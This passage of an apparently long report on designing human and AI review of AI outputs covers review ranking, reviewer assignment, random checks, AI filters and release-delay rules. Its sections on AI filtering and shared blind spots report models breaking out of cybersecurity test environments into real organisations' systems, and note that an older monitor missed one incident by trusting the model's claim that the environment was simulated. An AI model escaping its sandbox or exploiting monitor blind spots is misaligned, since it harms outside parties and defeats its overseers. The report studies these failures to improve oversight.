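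*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which answers to review with a budget of 144 reviews. One ranked answers by risk alone, and the other by risk, ease of repair and harm. The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. The researchers had made half of them wrong, for example by changing a number or overstating a conclusion.

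| Ranking | Wrong answers that got no review | Wrong answers left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| By risk | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| By benefit | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The rankings by benefit and by risk tie on the share of wrong answers left unreviewed because neither could do much better. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed, and under both rankings nearly every review went to a wrong answer. However, about 102 of the wrong answers selected by benefit were repairable, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk.

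No people took part in the experiment. A fixed rule counted an answer as repaired if the source data supplied a definite correction, so this measures the ranking under ideal conditions. Park and colleagues also chose the chance of repair that the ranking assumed for each type of error, from 1.00 for a changed number to 0.09 for an overstated scope. Because the type of error largely determined whether the rule could repair it, the advantage of benefit ranking is partly built into the design. When the researchers randomly altered the assumed chances by up to 0.3, benefit ranking still left fewer errors unrepaired in 84% of trials.

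Benefit ranking also has a drawback for releases. In one run it sent nearly all the changed numbers to review but none of the 60 answers with an overstated scope. It left more harm-weighted error unread than risk ranking did, because some of the most harmful errors were hard to repair. That may suit an insurer that needs to correct letters today, but a release reviewer doesn't need to repair outputs on the spot, because the developer can retrain the model or hold it back. For a release, the second factor in the formula should be the chance that the reviewer *recognises* the fault.

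### Matching outputs to reviewers

The chance of recognising a fault depends on who is reading. In learning to defer, a developer trains a model to decide whether to answer each case or pass it to a person. Muric and Minton describe a method by Mozannar and Sontag that learns both tasks together, and a later one by Verma and Nalisnick that chooses the most suitable of several experts. Park and colleagues describe other versions that limit workload and divide the cases among the model and the experts all at once.

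Workload limits change the answer, because the best reviewer for each case may be the same person. Suppose a virologist and a generalist can each read 100 outputs. There are 100 outputs about biology and 100 about coding, with ten faulty ones in each group, and the reviewers have these catch rates:

| | Biology faults | Coding faults |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | 90% | 80% |
| Generalist | 40% | 70% |

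The virologist is better than the generalist at reviewing both the biology and the coding outputs. If each output went to the better reviewer, the virologist would get all 200 but have time for only half, and would catch 8.5 faults on average by reading a random half. If the outputs were split evenly at random between the two reviewers, they would catch 14. Giving the biology outputs to the virologist and the coding outputs to the generalist would catch 16.

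In general, the developer chooses who reads what to maximise

Σ xᵢⱼ × pᵢ × cᵢⱼ × hᵢ

where xᵢⱼ is 1 if reviewer j reads output i and 0 otherwise, pᵢ is the chance that the output is faulty, cᵢⱼ is the reviewer's catch rate for that kind of output, and hᵢ is the harm. No reviewer j may read more than Bⱼ outputs, and each output gets at most one reader. This is a standard assignment problem that a computer solves quickly. Training a model and its deferral rule together is harder, and Mozannar and colleagues have proved that finding the best linear version is intractable in general.

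The main obstacle in a release review is estimating how often each reviewer catches each kind of fault. If ten reviewers each check 100 planted faults of each of five kinds, that takes 5,000 readings, or 500 hours at six minutes each. A developer with a short review window will usually have to match reviewers to faults by speciality and test only the pairings it is unsure about.

### How much review does an agent need?

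*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence ranking to work out how much human review an agent needs before a firm can rely on it. READY, which Scale AI developed, takes a required success rate and searches for the cheapest review policy that meets it.

They tested it on 750 clinical audits. In each one, an AI agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It answered yes, no, or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and stated its confidence as a percentage. The policy accepts the answer if the confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. The success rate of agent and reviewers together is

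R = A × a + (1 − A) × h

where A is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those answers, and h is the success rate of human review. The cost per case is the agent's cost plus (1 − A) times the cost of a human review. READY picks the threshold that minimises this cost while keeping R at or above the target.

A threshold may fit one set of cases by luck, so Chatrath and colleagues chose theirs on 375 audits and tested it unchanged on the other 375. They aimed five points above the target on the first half. A policy passed only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range on the second half met the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies passed with the five-point margin and 46% without it.

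Sixteen AI systems went through the test. Without review, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For a target of 76%, READY sent 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits to people and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Between a right answer and a wrong one picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where 50% is chance. With random selection, about 48% of either system's audits would have had to go to people to reach the 81% that READY aimed for on the first half.

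Both policies exceeded the 76% target, with combined success rates of 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4, so their review percentages are higher than the minimum needed to reach it. Part of the excess comes from the safety margin and part from agents using only a few confidence values, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five, and the only policy that met the target for it was to review everything. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with only 10.9% review, but the confidence interval for that success rate went down to 72.5%, so the policy failed.

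All of these figures assume that human review gives the right answer 90% of the time. Nobody reviewed the audits in the experiment. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the calculation with other values, and the difference between the two systems changes a great deal:

| Assumed success of human review | Sonnet 5 audits sent to people | GPT-5.4 audits sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
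| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

With perfect reviewers, the two systems need almost the same amount of review. The worse the reviewers are, the more it matters that the agent can detect its own errors.

The calculation also uses the same reviewer success rate for every case, although reviewers receive the cases the agent found hardest. A rough estimate from the published accuracies is that Sonnet 5 was right on fewer than half of the audits that READY sent to people. To reach 90% accuracy overall, reviewers would then have to correct about 80% of its wrong answers without making any right ones wrong. In the coding experiment described earlier, people fixed only 39% of silent faults, though the tasks were very different.

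A success rate of 76% is also low for medical work. No policy can exceed the reviewers' own success rate of 90%. With a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its audits to people. For this task, choosing which audits to review saved a lot of work only when the target was modest.

### One reader or two

The strongest evidence that a score can direct human attention safely comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two ways of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each one. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each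 that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and after reading the images themselves, they could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 or above.

| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
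| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI-supported group needed 181 readings per cancer found, and the control group 419. False alarms were about equally common in both groups.

The last two rows show the latest results, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (2026). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one, some of which the readers had missed. The AI-supported group had slightly fewer, but the difference could be chance. The trial was designed to show that the new procedure was not much worse than the standard one, and it did.

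The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from choosing which scans got a second reader, because the AI also pointed out suspicious areas to the radiologists. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

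The trial was safer than many plans for AI review because it had two protections that a developer lacks if it sends only suspicious outputs to people. A radiologist read every examination, and a low score only removed the second reader. The doctors also eventually learned about many of the missed cancers, because patients came back with symptoms.

### Errors that never reach a person

Ranking outputs by the model's confidence misses errors made with high confidence. In the half of the audits where Sonnet 5 was most confident, it was wrong 16% of the time, and those errors made up about 30% of all its errors. For GPT-5.4, the most confident half contained 38% of its errors. When the agents answered that a case was medically ambiguous, they were right about a third of the time but stated an average confidence of 80%.

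The same thing happens in breast screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, found that the AI system used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but to only 45% of those that appeared between screenings. Under the MASAI rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55%. Some of these cancers probably weren't visible yet, so a second reader would not have found all of them.

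The meaning of a score can also change. In the Norwegian study, a newer version of the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, while the share for cancers found between screenings stayed about the same as with the older version, at 44.5%. A hospital that kept its old threshold after the update would therefore have been using a different test. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system, already used in hospitals, that ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time when outside researchers checked it, a problem that routine use had not revealed. AI developers may find that each new checkpoint states its confidence differently, so a threshold chosen on one checkpoint needs retesting on the next. Chatrath and colleagues require a new run whenever the agent changes materially.

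New kinds of input are a harder problem because the model that produces the confidence score wasn't trained on them. *PAIRAUDIT* (Tao and Jiang, 2026) studied programs that detect attacks on computer networks. When one type of attack was left out of the training data, the programs often labelled it harmless with high confidence. Reviewers could check 10% of cases, and giving them the least confident ones first left many of these attacks unreviewed.

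PairAudit looks for cases whose labels fit badly with those of connected cases, and proposes replacing up to a third of the review queue with them. To test the proposal, it draws random pairs, each with one proposed case and one case it would replace, and a reviewer labels both. The swap goes ahead only if the proposed cases turn out to contain more errors.

| Test data | Reviews | Errors corrected, least confident first | Errors corrected, PairAudit | Reviews spent on deciding |
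|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW | 2,531 | 225 | 328 | 5.7% |
| CICIDS | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 | 5.0% |
| X-IIoTID | 1,419 | 440 | 781 | 5.1% |
| TON | 1,141 | 383 | 463 | 6.9% |

On a separate dataset where the proposed swap was bad, PairAudit rejected it after 66 labels. It ended with 23 fewer corrections than the original queue, out of 1,120, while accepting the swap without a test would have lost 257. This supports testing any new ranking on a few reviews before relying on it. The gains came mostly from unfamiliar attacks, and on X-IIoTID reviewers corrected 121 fewer errors of familiar types. Tao and Jiang chose the tasks after the fact and used the datasets' labels as the reviewers' answers, so their simulated reviewers made no mistakes.

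People should review comparisons that the grading rules don't settle, even when an automated grader is confident. For example, one answer may be more complete and the other shorter, and the rules may not specify which matters more. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI graders on 1,345 such conflicts, with instructions to leave them undecided. The graders still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. An ordinary program can find these conflicts by comparing the scores on each criterion, then send them to people.

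### A reserved share of random checks

Random checks are the only way to find faults that no score reveals. The developer or firm sets aside part of the budget, picks outputs at random from those that the ranking would leave unread, and mixes them into the reviewers' queue without marking them.

Replacing some ranked reviews with random ones usually means catching fewer faults. Suppose a firm has 10,000 outputs and time to review the 1,000 ranked highest. The last 100 of those contain four faulty outputs, and about 1% of the unread outputs are faulty. If the firm replaces those 100 reviews with reviews of randomly chosen unread outputs, reviewers will see one faulty output on average instead of four. At a catch rate of 70%, the firm catches about two fewer faults.

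In return, it has a chance of noticing when the ranking stops working. The table shows how likely reviewers are to catch at least one fault among the random checks, at the same catch rate:

| Share of unread outputs that are faulty | 100 random checks | 300 random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 19% |

A hundred random checks will therefore reveal a large failure of the ranking, such as a new kind of input that the agent handles badly, but not a rare one. If the checks find no faults, we can conclude from the rule of three only that fewer than 4.3% of the unread outputs are faulty. An insurer that makes 100 random checks a week can lower that limit to 1% in a little over four weeks, provided that the agent and the letters don't change. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 43 weeks, and by then the insurer would probably have replaced the agent.

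The insurer can make better use of the same number of checks if it groups the unread outputs by how much harm a fault could do. It might randomly check one in 20 letters that promise a payment and one in 200 that only confirm an address. To estimate the overall fault rate, it would weight each group's rate by the number of letters in the group.

Before a release, random checks may take almost no reviewer time away from the ranked queue, because that queue can be very short. For example, OpenAI's monitor flagged only 34 of GPT-6 Astra's coding sessions for serious misconduct. A team with time for 3,000 reviews could read all 34 and use the other 2,966 on randomly chosen sessions that the monitor had passed. If reviewers found no serious misconduct in those, the team could conclude that fewer than about 0.14% of the passed sessions contain it, assuming that reviewers catch 70% of cases. That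 limit is more than twice the 0.063% of sessions that the monitor flagged, so the passed sessions could still contain more serious misconduct than the flagged ones.

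## Can AI do part of the reviewing?

AI can do much of the reading in a review, and some recent reviews were too large for people to read without it. Reviewers use it in three ways. As a filter, it reads every output and sends only the suspicious ones to people. This saves the most time when faults are rare, but people never see the faults it misses. As an assistant, it points out possible faults to a person who reads everything and decides. In recent experiments, this saved people some time but did not clearly make them more accurate. As the sole grader, it gives the verdict itself. This is the fastest way, but nobody corrects its mistakes unless people check a sample.

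### The same outputs, reviewed in different ways

In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a person spends three minutes on each output, catching 70% of the faults and wrongly flagging 5% of the sound outputs. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90% of the faults but wrongly flags 20% of the sound outputs, and its mistakes are independent of the person's. It would flag 214 outputs, 18 of them faulty.

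| Arrangement | Hours of human work | Working days for one person | Faults caught | Sound outputs held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 | 8.3 | 14 | 49 |
| AI filter, person spends 3 minutes on each flag | 10.7 | 1.8 | 12.6 | 10 |
| AI filter, person spends 6 minutes on each flag | 21.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 10 |
| Person with AI assistant, best case | 53.6 | 8.9 | 19.4 | 49 |
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 18 | 196 |

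The filter cuts the reading by 79%, but the review catches between one and two fewer faults. If the person spends some of the saved time reading the flagged outputs more slowly, the review catches more faults than the person would alone and still takes less than half as long. It can never catch more than 18, because nobody reads the other two faulty outputs. (The six-minute row uses the exponential formula for search time.)

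The assistant row is based on a reviewer who accepts every correct suggestion and dismisses every wrong one, spending a minute on each. Even then, the review takes longer than it would without the assistant, because the reviewer still reads everything and also handles the suggestions. An assistant saves time only if it makes the reading faster.

### When the pair beats its better half

Most experiments on people working with AI have compared the pair with the person alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) also compared the pair with the AI alone, using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

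On average, the human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The pair beat both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the pair 90%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In over 95% of the pairings they studied, the person had the final say.

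The effect also depended on the task. Pairs showed a loss when choosing between fixed options (−0.27) and a gain when creating something (0.19), though the gain could be due to chance. Deciding whether an output is faulty is a choice between fixed options, so the loss is the relevant result for most reviews. However, the results varied widely between experiments, and most of the AI systems tested were not generative.

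Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across studies that differ in other ways, but it favours using AI as a filter, which divides the work, over having a person and an AI judge the same output together.

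A Google DeepMind experiment on fact-checking had a similar result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing between AI and human ratings based on the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone.

The right comparison also depends on the organisation's rules. If an insurer must have a person sign off every letter, it can't use the AI alone, and a person and an AI that together score 69% are a large improvement on a person who scores 55% alone. A developer that is free to choose should first measure how well its reviewers and its AI reviewer each do alone.

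### AI as an assistant

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early OpenAI test of AI-assisted review. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded the changes. They then rated critiques of the code without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

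CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, caught more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs than the human reviewers did. People who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model. Their reviews were no more complete than the model's own, so their main contribution was to remove false alarms.

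McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap combines the effect of showing people critiques with the effect of the critic selecting which answers they saw again, so it doesn't measure how much the critiques alone helped. The code samples were short, so the results may not carry over to long agent runs.

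Two small experiments in 2026 tested ways to help people check the work of agents that browse the web. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that uses GPT-5.4 to pick out the web pages an agent's answer is based on, highlight the relevant parts and let the reader work on the pages directly. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, with up to five minutes per answer. They used the tool for four answers and an ordinary chat display for the other four.

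In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology firm each judge eight answers, with or without a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand to imitate AI help.

| Study | Time per item, without and with help | Right verdicts | Confidence, from 1 to 7 |
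|---|---|---|---|
| *HANSEL* | 168 and 130 seconds (right answers only) | 75% and 82% | 4.82 and 6.05 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 233 and 221 seconds | 73% and 77% | 4.17 and 4.60 |

People gave four more right answers out of 56 with the tool in the *HANSEL* experiment and two more out of 48 in the other, and either gain could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, *HANSEL* users submitted the right answer 19 times out of 28, compared with 17 without the tool.

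In the checklist experiment, people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. Those who wrongly accepted an answer rated their confidence at 4.82 with the checklist and 3.64 without it. One reason may be that the checklist repeated the agent's own claims, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reader saw a green tick. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but less so when it showed only search results and evidence.

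Some of the time saved may come from better displays rather than AI judgement. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agent runs using a better display of the same kind of record. They were 59 seconds faster on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds faster on questions about the files it had produced. A developer could get part of the benefit by improving how it displays transcripts.

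AI suggestions can also slow a review down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial from late 2024 in which code reviewers who were shown AI-written fixes took 5.5% longer, because they felt obliged to check the fixes as well as the original code. Showing the fixes only to the programmer who had to make the change removed the delay. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a study by Cihan and colleagues in which programmers resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but their changes took longer to close.

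The extra reading is worthwhile if the suggestions expose serious faults, but they don't always. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code with or without a review from ChatGPT, and the only significant gain from having one was that they found more minor issues. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers, a significantly lower share than for suggestions from people. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that when there are too many false alarms, readers start ignoring the feedback and miss the real problems.

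### AI as a filter: 141,006 evaluation runs

The largest published example of AI filtering comes from a search for unauthorised access. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then checked whether Claude had done anything similar in its own hacking tests, which should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

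| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Review begins; Anthropic stops all its hacking evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents, involving six runs |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its evaluation partner, Irregular, and contacts the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

The review covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic explained in September that it had used an "agentic search", in which AI agents did the searching, because of the volume and its wish to disclose incidents quickly. People stopped the tests, worked with Irregular on the review and contacted the victims. Anthropic's accounts don't include the number of staff who took part or the hours they spent.

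People could not have done the reading in that time. At six minutes per run, 141,006 runs would take about 14,100 hours, or 235 working days for ten reviewers with six productive hours a day. Six minutes is also far too short, since the six runs that caused the incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A random sample would not have helped much either, because 3,000 runs would have had about a 12% chance of including any of those six.

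But in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that the search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This process found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four known incidents tested the process in the way planted faults would. Finding all four is encouraging but weak evidence, because a process that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

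The AI search cut the time to a first list of incidents to about a day, but it did little to shorten the much longer work of judging them. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, after studying the transcripts more thoroughly and re-running the models from points within them, it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. Anthropic said the earlier analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose quickly, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. METR's independent investigation will last at least eight weeks.

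A filter can also overload the people who receive its flags. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for faults in its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 problems were appearing faster than the company could filter or fix them, partly because a person had to judge every flag. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of those in use. People had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

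This mistake is easy to make when most flags are false. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the AI reviewer raises about 11 false alarms for every real fault, and a person who has just dismissed ten in a row may expect to dismiss the next. Anthropic said in August that it was tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. A developer that sets up a filter should therefore measure how often its people miss real faults in flagged outputs, as well as how often the filter misses faults.

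### AI as the sole grader

A review with no person involved takes as long as the computing does. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether a draft risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude began it by noting its conflict of interest as a Claude model assessing Anthropic's work.

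Building a reliable grader takes longer. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes 96 experiments done to develop a program that judges whether an agent completed a task on a computer. The researchers also needed people to label a set of agent runs so that they could test the program against human judgement. The human work therefore moves to the start of the project, and the grader saves work overall only if the developer uses it many times.

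An AI reviewer can describe a defect and still approve the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models as the only reviewers of code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, the small model Haiku approved 28 wrong changes, and it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. A developer that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would have lost those 16 findings. A person could recover them by reading the comments on approved changes, or a program could list every approved change whose review mentions a specific defect.

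When an AI is the sole grader, the audit of its work also needs to be large enough. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, AI agents did the literature review. They screened 15,495 records, examined 2,403 papers in full and kept 420. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step, which they call a sanity check. Even if all 30 had been right, the error rate could still be as high as 10% by the rule of three. The researchers also had an agent from another model family check random samples. It largely agreed with the original agents, but they note that models from different families may make similar errors.

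### Shared blind spots and reviews that nobody would do

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may miss the same faults as the model they check, in which case their approval adds little evidence. In the September account, Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor that runs after the fact, based on Claude Opus 4.8, would probably have missed the most serious incident. It read the reviewed model's written reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, and treated the activity as permitted. Human second readers similarly drift towards an earlier verdict if they can see it. Anthropic's newer monitors, built to detect attempts to leave a test environment, reliably caught the behaviour, so the weakness was in the older monitor's design.

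People may also stop looking once an AI reviewer approves. In support of this, people who wrongly accepted an agent's answer became more confident, and in Lijo's experiment an AI reviewer checked less when told to expect few errors. But laxer review doesn't always lead to more visible faults. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to have to fix something within a week of submitting AI-written code than after submitting other code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to add new features, so they seem mostly to have been busier. The study's estimate of the excess of fixes over new features was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, although the data didn't link each fix to the change that caused it.

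The reply to both objections is that often nobody would otherwise have reviewed the material. Before July, Anthropic generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and it missed the four incidents, the earliest of which happened in January. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July hadn't noticed anything either. Some material in scientific papers also goes unreviewed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several remarked that the AI had read the code behind a paper, which human reviewers rarely open because it takes too long. One AI reviewer found a flaw that, if real, would undermine a paper's core data.

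This reply is strong when the AI reads what people would never have read. An AI reviewer that catches only half of the faults in 141,006 runs still finds far more than people who read 3,000 of them. The reply is much weaker when the AI replaces reading that people were already doing, for example when a claims handler stops opening letters that an AI reviewer has approved. The firm then loses whatever the handler would have caught, and the size of that loss depends on shared blind spots.

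One of the scientists also checked some of the AI's findings with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. This is quicker than reading the code by hand, but both systems may have made the same mistake. A developer can guard against this with the random human checks described earlier, which don't depend on the AI reviewer's judgement.

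## How long should a release wait?

A developer should keep reviewing a model until another day of review would prevent less harm, on average, than the delay would cost. In the worked example below, that means waiting about 17 days. Changing a single input can make the wait zero or 40 days, and developers can only guess the values of most inputs. In practice they use simpler policies, such as a fixed minimum wait, a deadline for the reviewer, or a condition that the model must meet.

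### A stopping rule

Suppose a finished model may contain one serious fault that nobody has found yet. Let p be the chance that the fault is there, m the average number of days reviewers would need to find it, L the loss that the developer avoids by finding it before release, and c the cost of each day of delay. Under the exponential model of search, reviewers have roughly a 1/m chance per day of finding a fault that exists. Another day of review is worth its cost as long as

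(p / m) × L > c

The developer should therefore release the model once p drops below c × m / L.

Every clean day lowers p, because reviewers would probably have noticed a fault by then. If the chance was q at the start, then after t clean days it is

p = q × exp(−t / m) / (q × exp(−t / m) + 1 − q)

The top line is the chance that the fault exists and reviewers have missed it so far. The bottom line adds the chance that there was never a fault. Setting p equal to the threshold p* = c × m / L and solving for t gives

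t = m × ln( [q / (1 − q)] / [p* / (1 − p*)] )

Suppose the starting chance of a fault is 10%, finding it takes 10 days on average, the loss is 1,000 and each day of review costs 2, in the same unit as the loss. The first day of review is worth 0.1 / 10 × 1,000 = 10, or five times its cost. Review stops being worth its cost when the chance of a fault falls to 2 × 10 / 1,000 = 2%, which happens after 10 × ln(5.44), or about 17 clean days. Further clean days only lower the chance, so later review would not be worth its cost either.

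The developer can use the same inputs to evaluate a different limit. The net benefit is the expected loss avoided minus the expected cost of the delay, where the delay is the number of days until the review finds the fault or reaches the limit.

| Longest wait | Chance of finding the fault, if it exists | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 26% | 20 |
| 7 days | 50% | 37 |
| 17 days | 82% | 49 |
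| 30 days | 95% | 39 |
| 60 days | 99.8% | −10 |

A three-day review loses more than half of the possible benefit, while a 30-day review loses only a fifth. Here, a review that is somewhat too long loses less than one that is too short, but a 60-day review is worse than no review.

### Inputs that nobody knows

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their starting values.

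| Input | Starting value | Best wait with other values |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault | 10% | 2%: none; 5%: 9 days; 20%: 25 days |
| Average days to find it | 10 | 5: 12 days; 20: 20 days; 50: none |
| Loss avoided | 1,000 | 200: none; 500: 10 days; 10,000: 40 days |
| Daily cost of delay | 2 | 1: 24 days; 4: 10 days; 10: none |

Making the fault ten times as costly adds only 23 days to the review. Faults that take longer to find justify a longer review up to a point, but when a fault takes 50 days to find, each day of searching achieves so little that the developer should release at once or find a better search method.

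A developer might estimate the chance of a fault from its earlier models. If one of its last ten had a serious fault, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of models with such faults runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Across that range, the best wait runs from none to 37 days. The developer can also plant faults to measure how quickly reviewers find them, but the results apply only to faults of the kinds planted.

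The loss in the formula depends on whose harm is counted. A developer that expects to bear a fifth of the harm, with its users and third parties bearing the rest, would enter 200 instead of 1,000 and release without any review. This is a strong argument for letting someone other than the developer set the length of the review.

Evidence about the daily cost is contradictory. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay to the training of its next model, and its shares closed 15.9% higher, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. It also quotes an October post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

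### A fixed minimum wait

Setting the same minimum number of days for every model avoids the need for these estimates. The most detailed recent proposal is annawang's (2026) LessWrong forum post, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The wait would apply before a developer's own staff start using a model, which is usually well before the public does.

Under one proposal, the developer saves checkpoints throughout training and gives an auditor a hash of each one, which is a short fingerprint of its exact weights. The company may then use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a set number of calendar days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have problems that take longer to appear, for example when they work in large groups or on long tasks.

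The developer could keep training the model during the wait. Blocking the next round of training would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints, and annawang also expects it to create an "algorithmic overhang", a backlog of research ideas that developers could later apply all at once. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model already doing damage.

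Several parts of the plan are still open. It covers a family of models once one of its checkpoints is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete a wait, so someone must measure capability before the wait begins. The proposal sets neither the penalty for wrongly claiming an exemption nor the deadline for a public body to confirm an emergency release. The hash proves which version the developer filed, but not that anyone tested it well, so a developer could let ten days pass and learn almost nothing.

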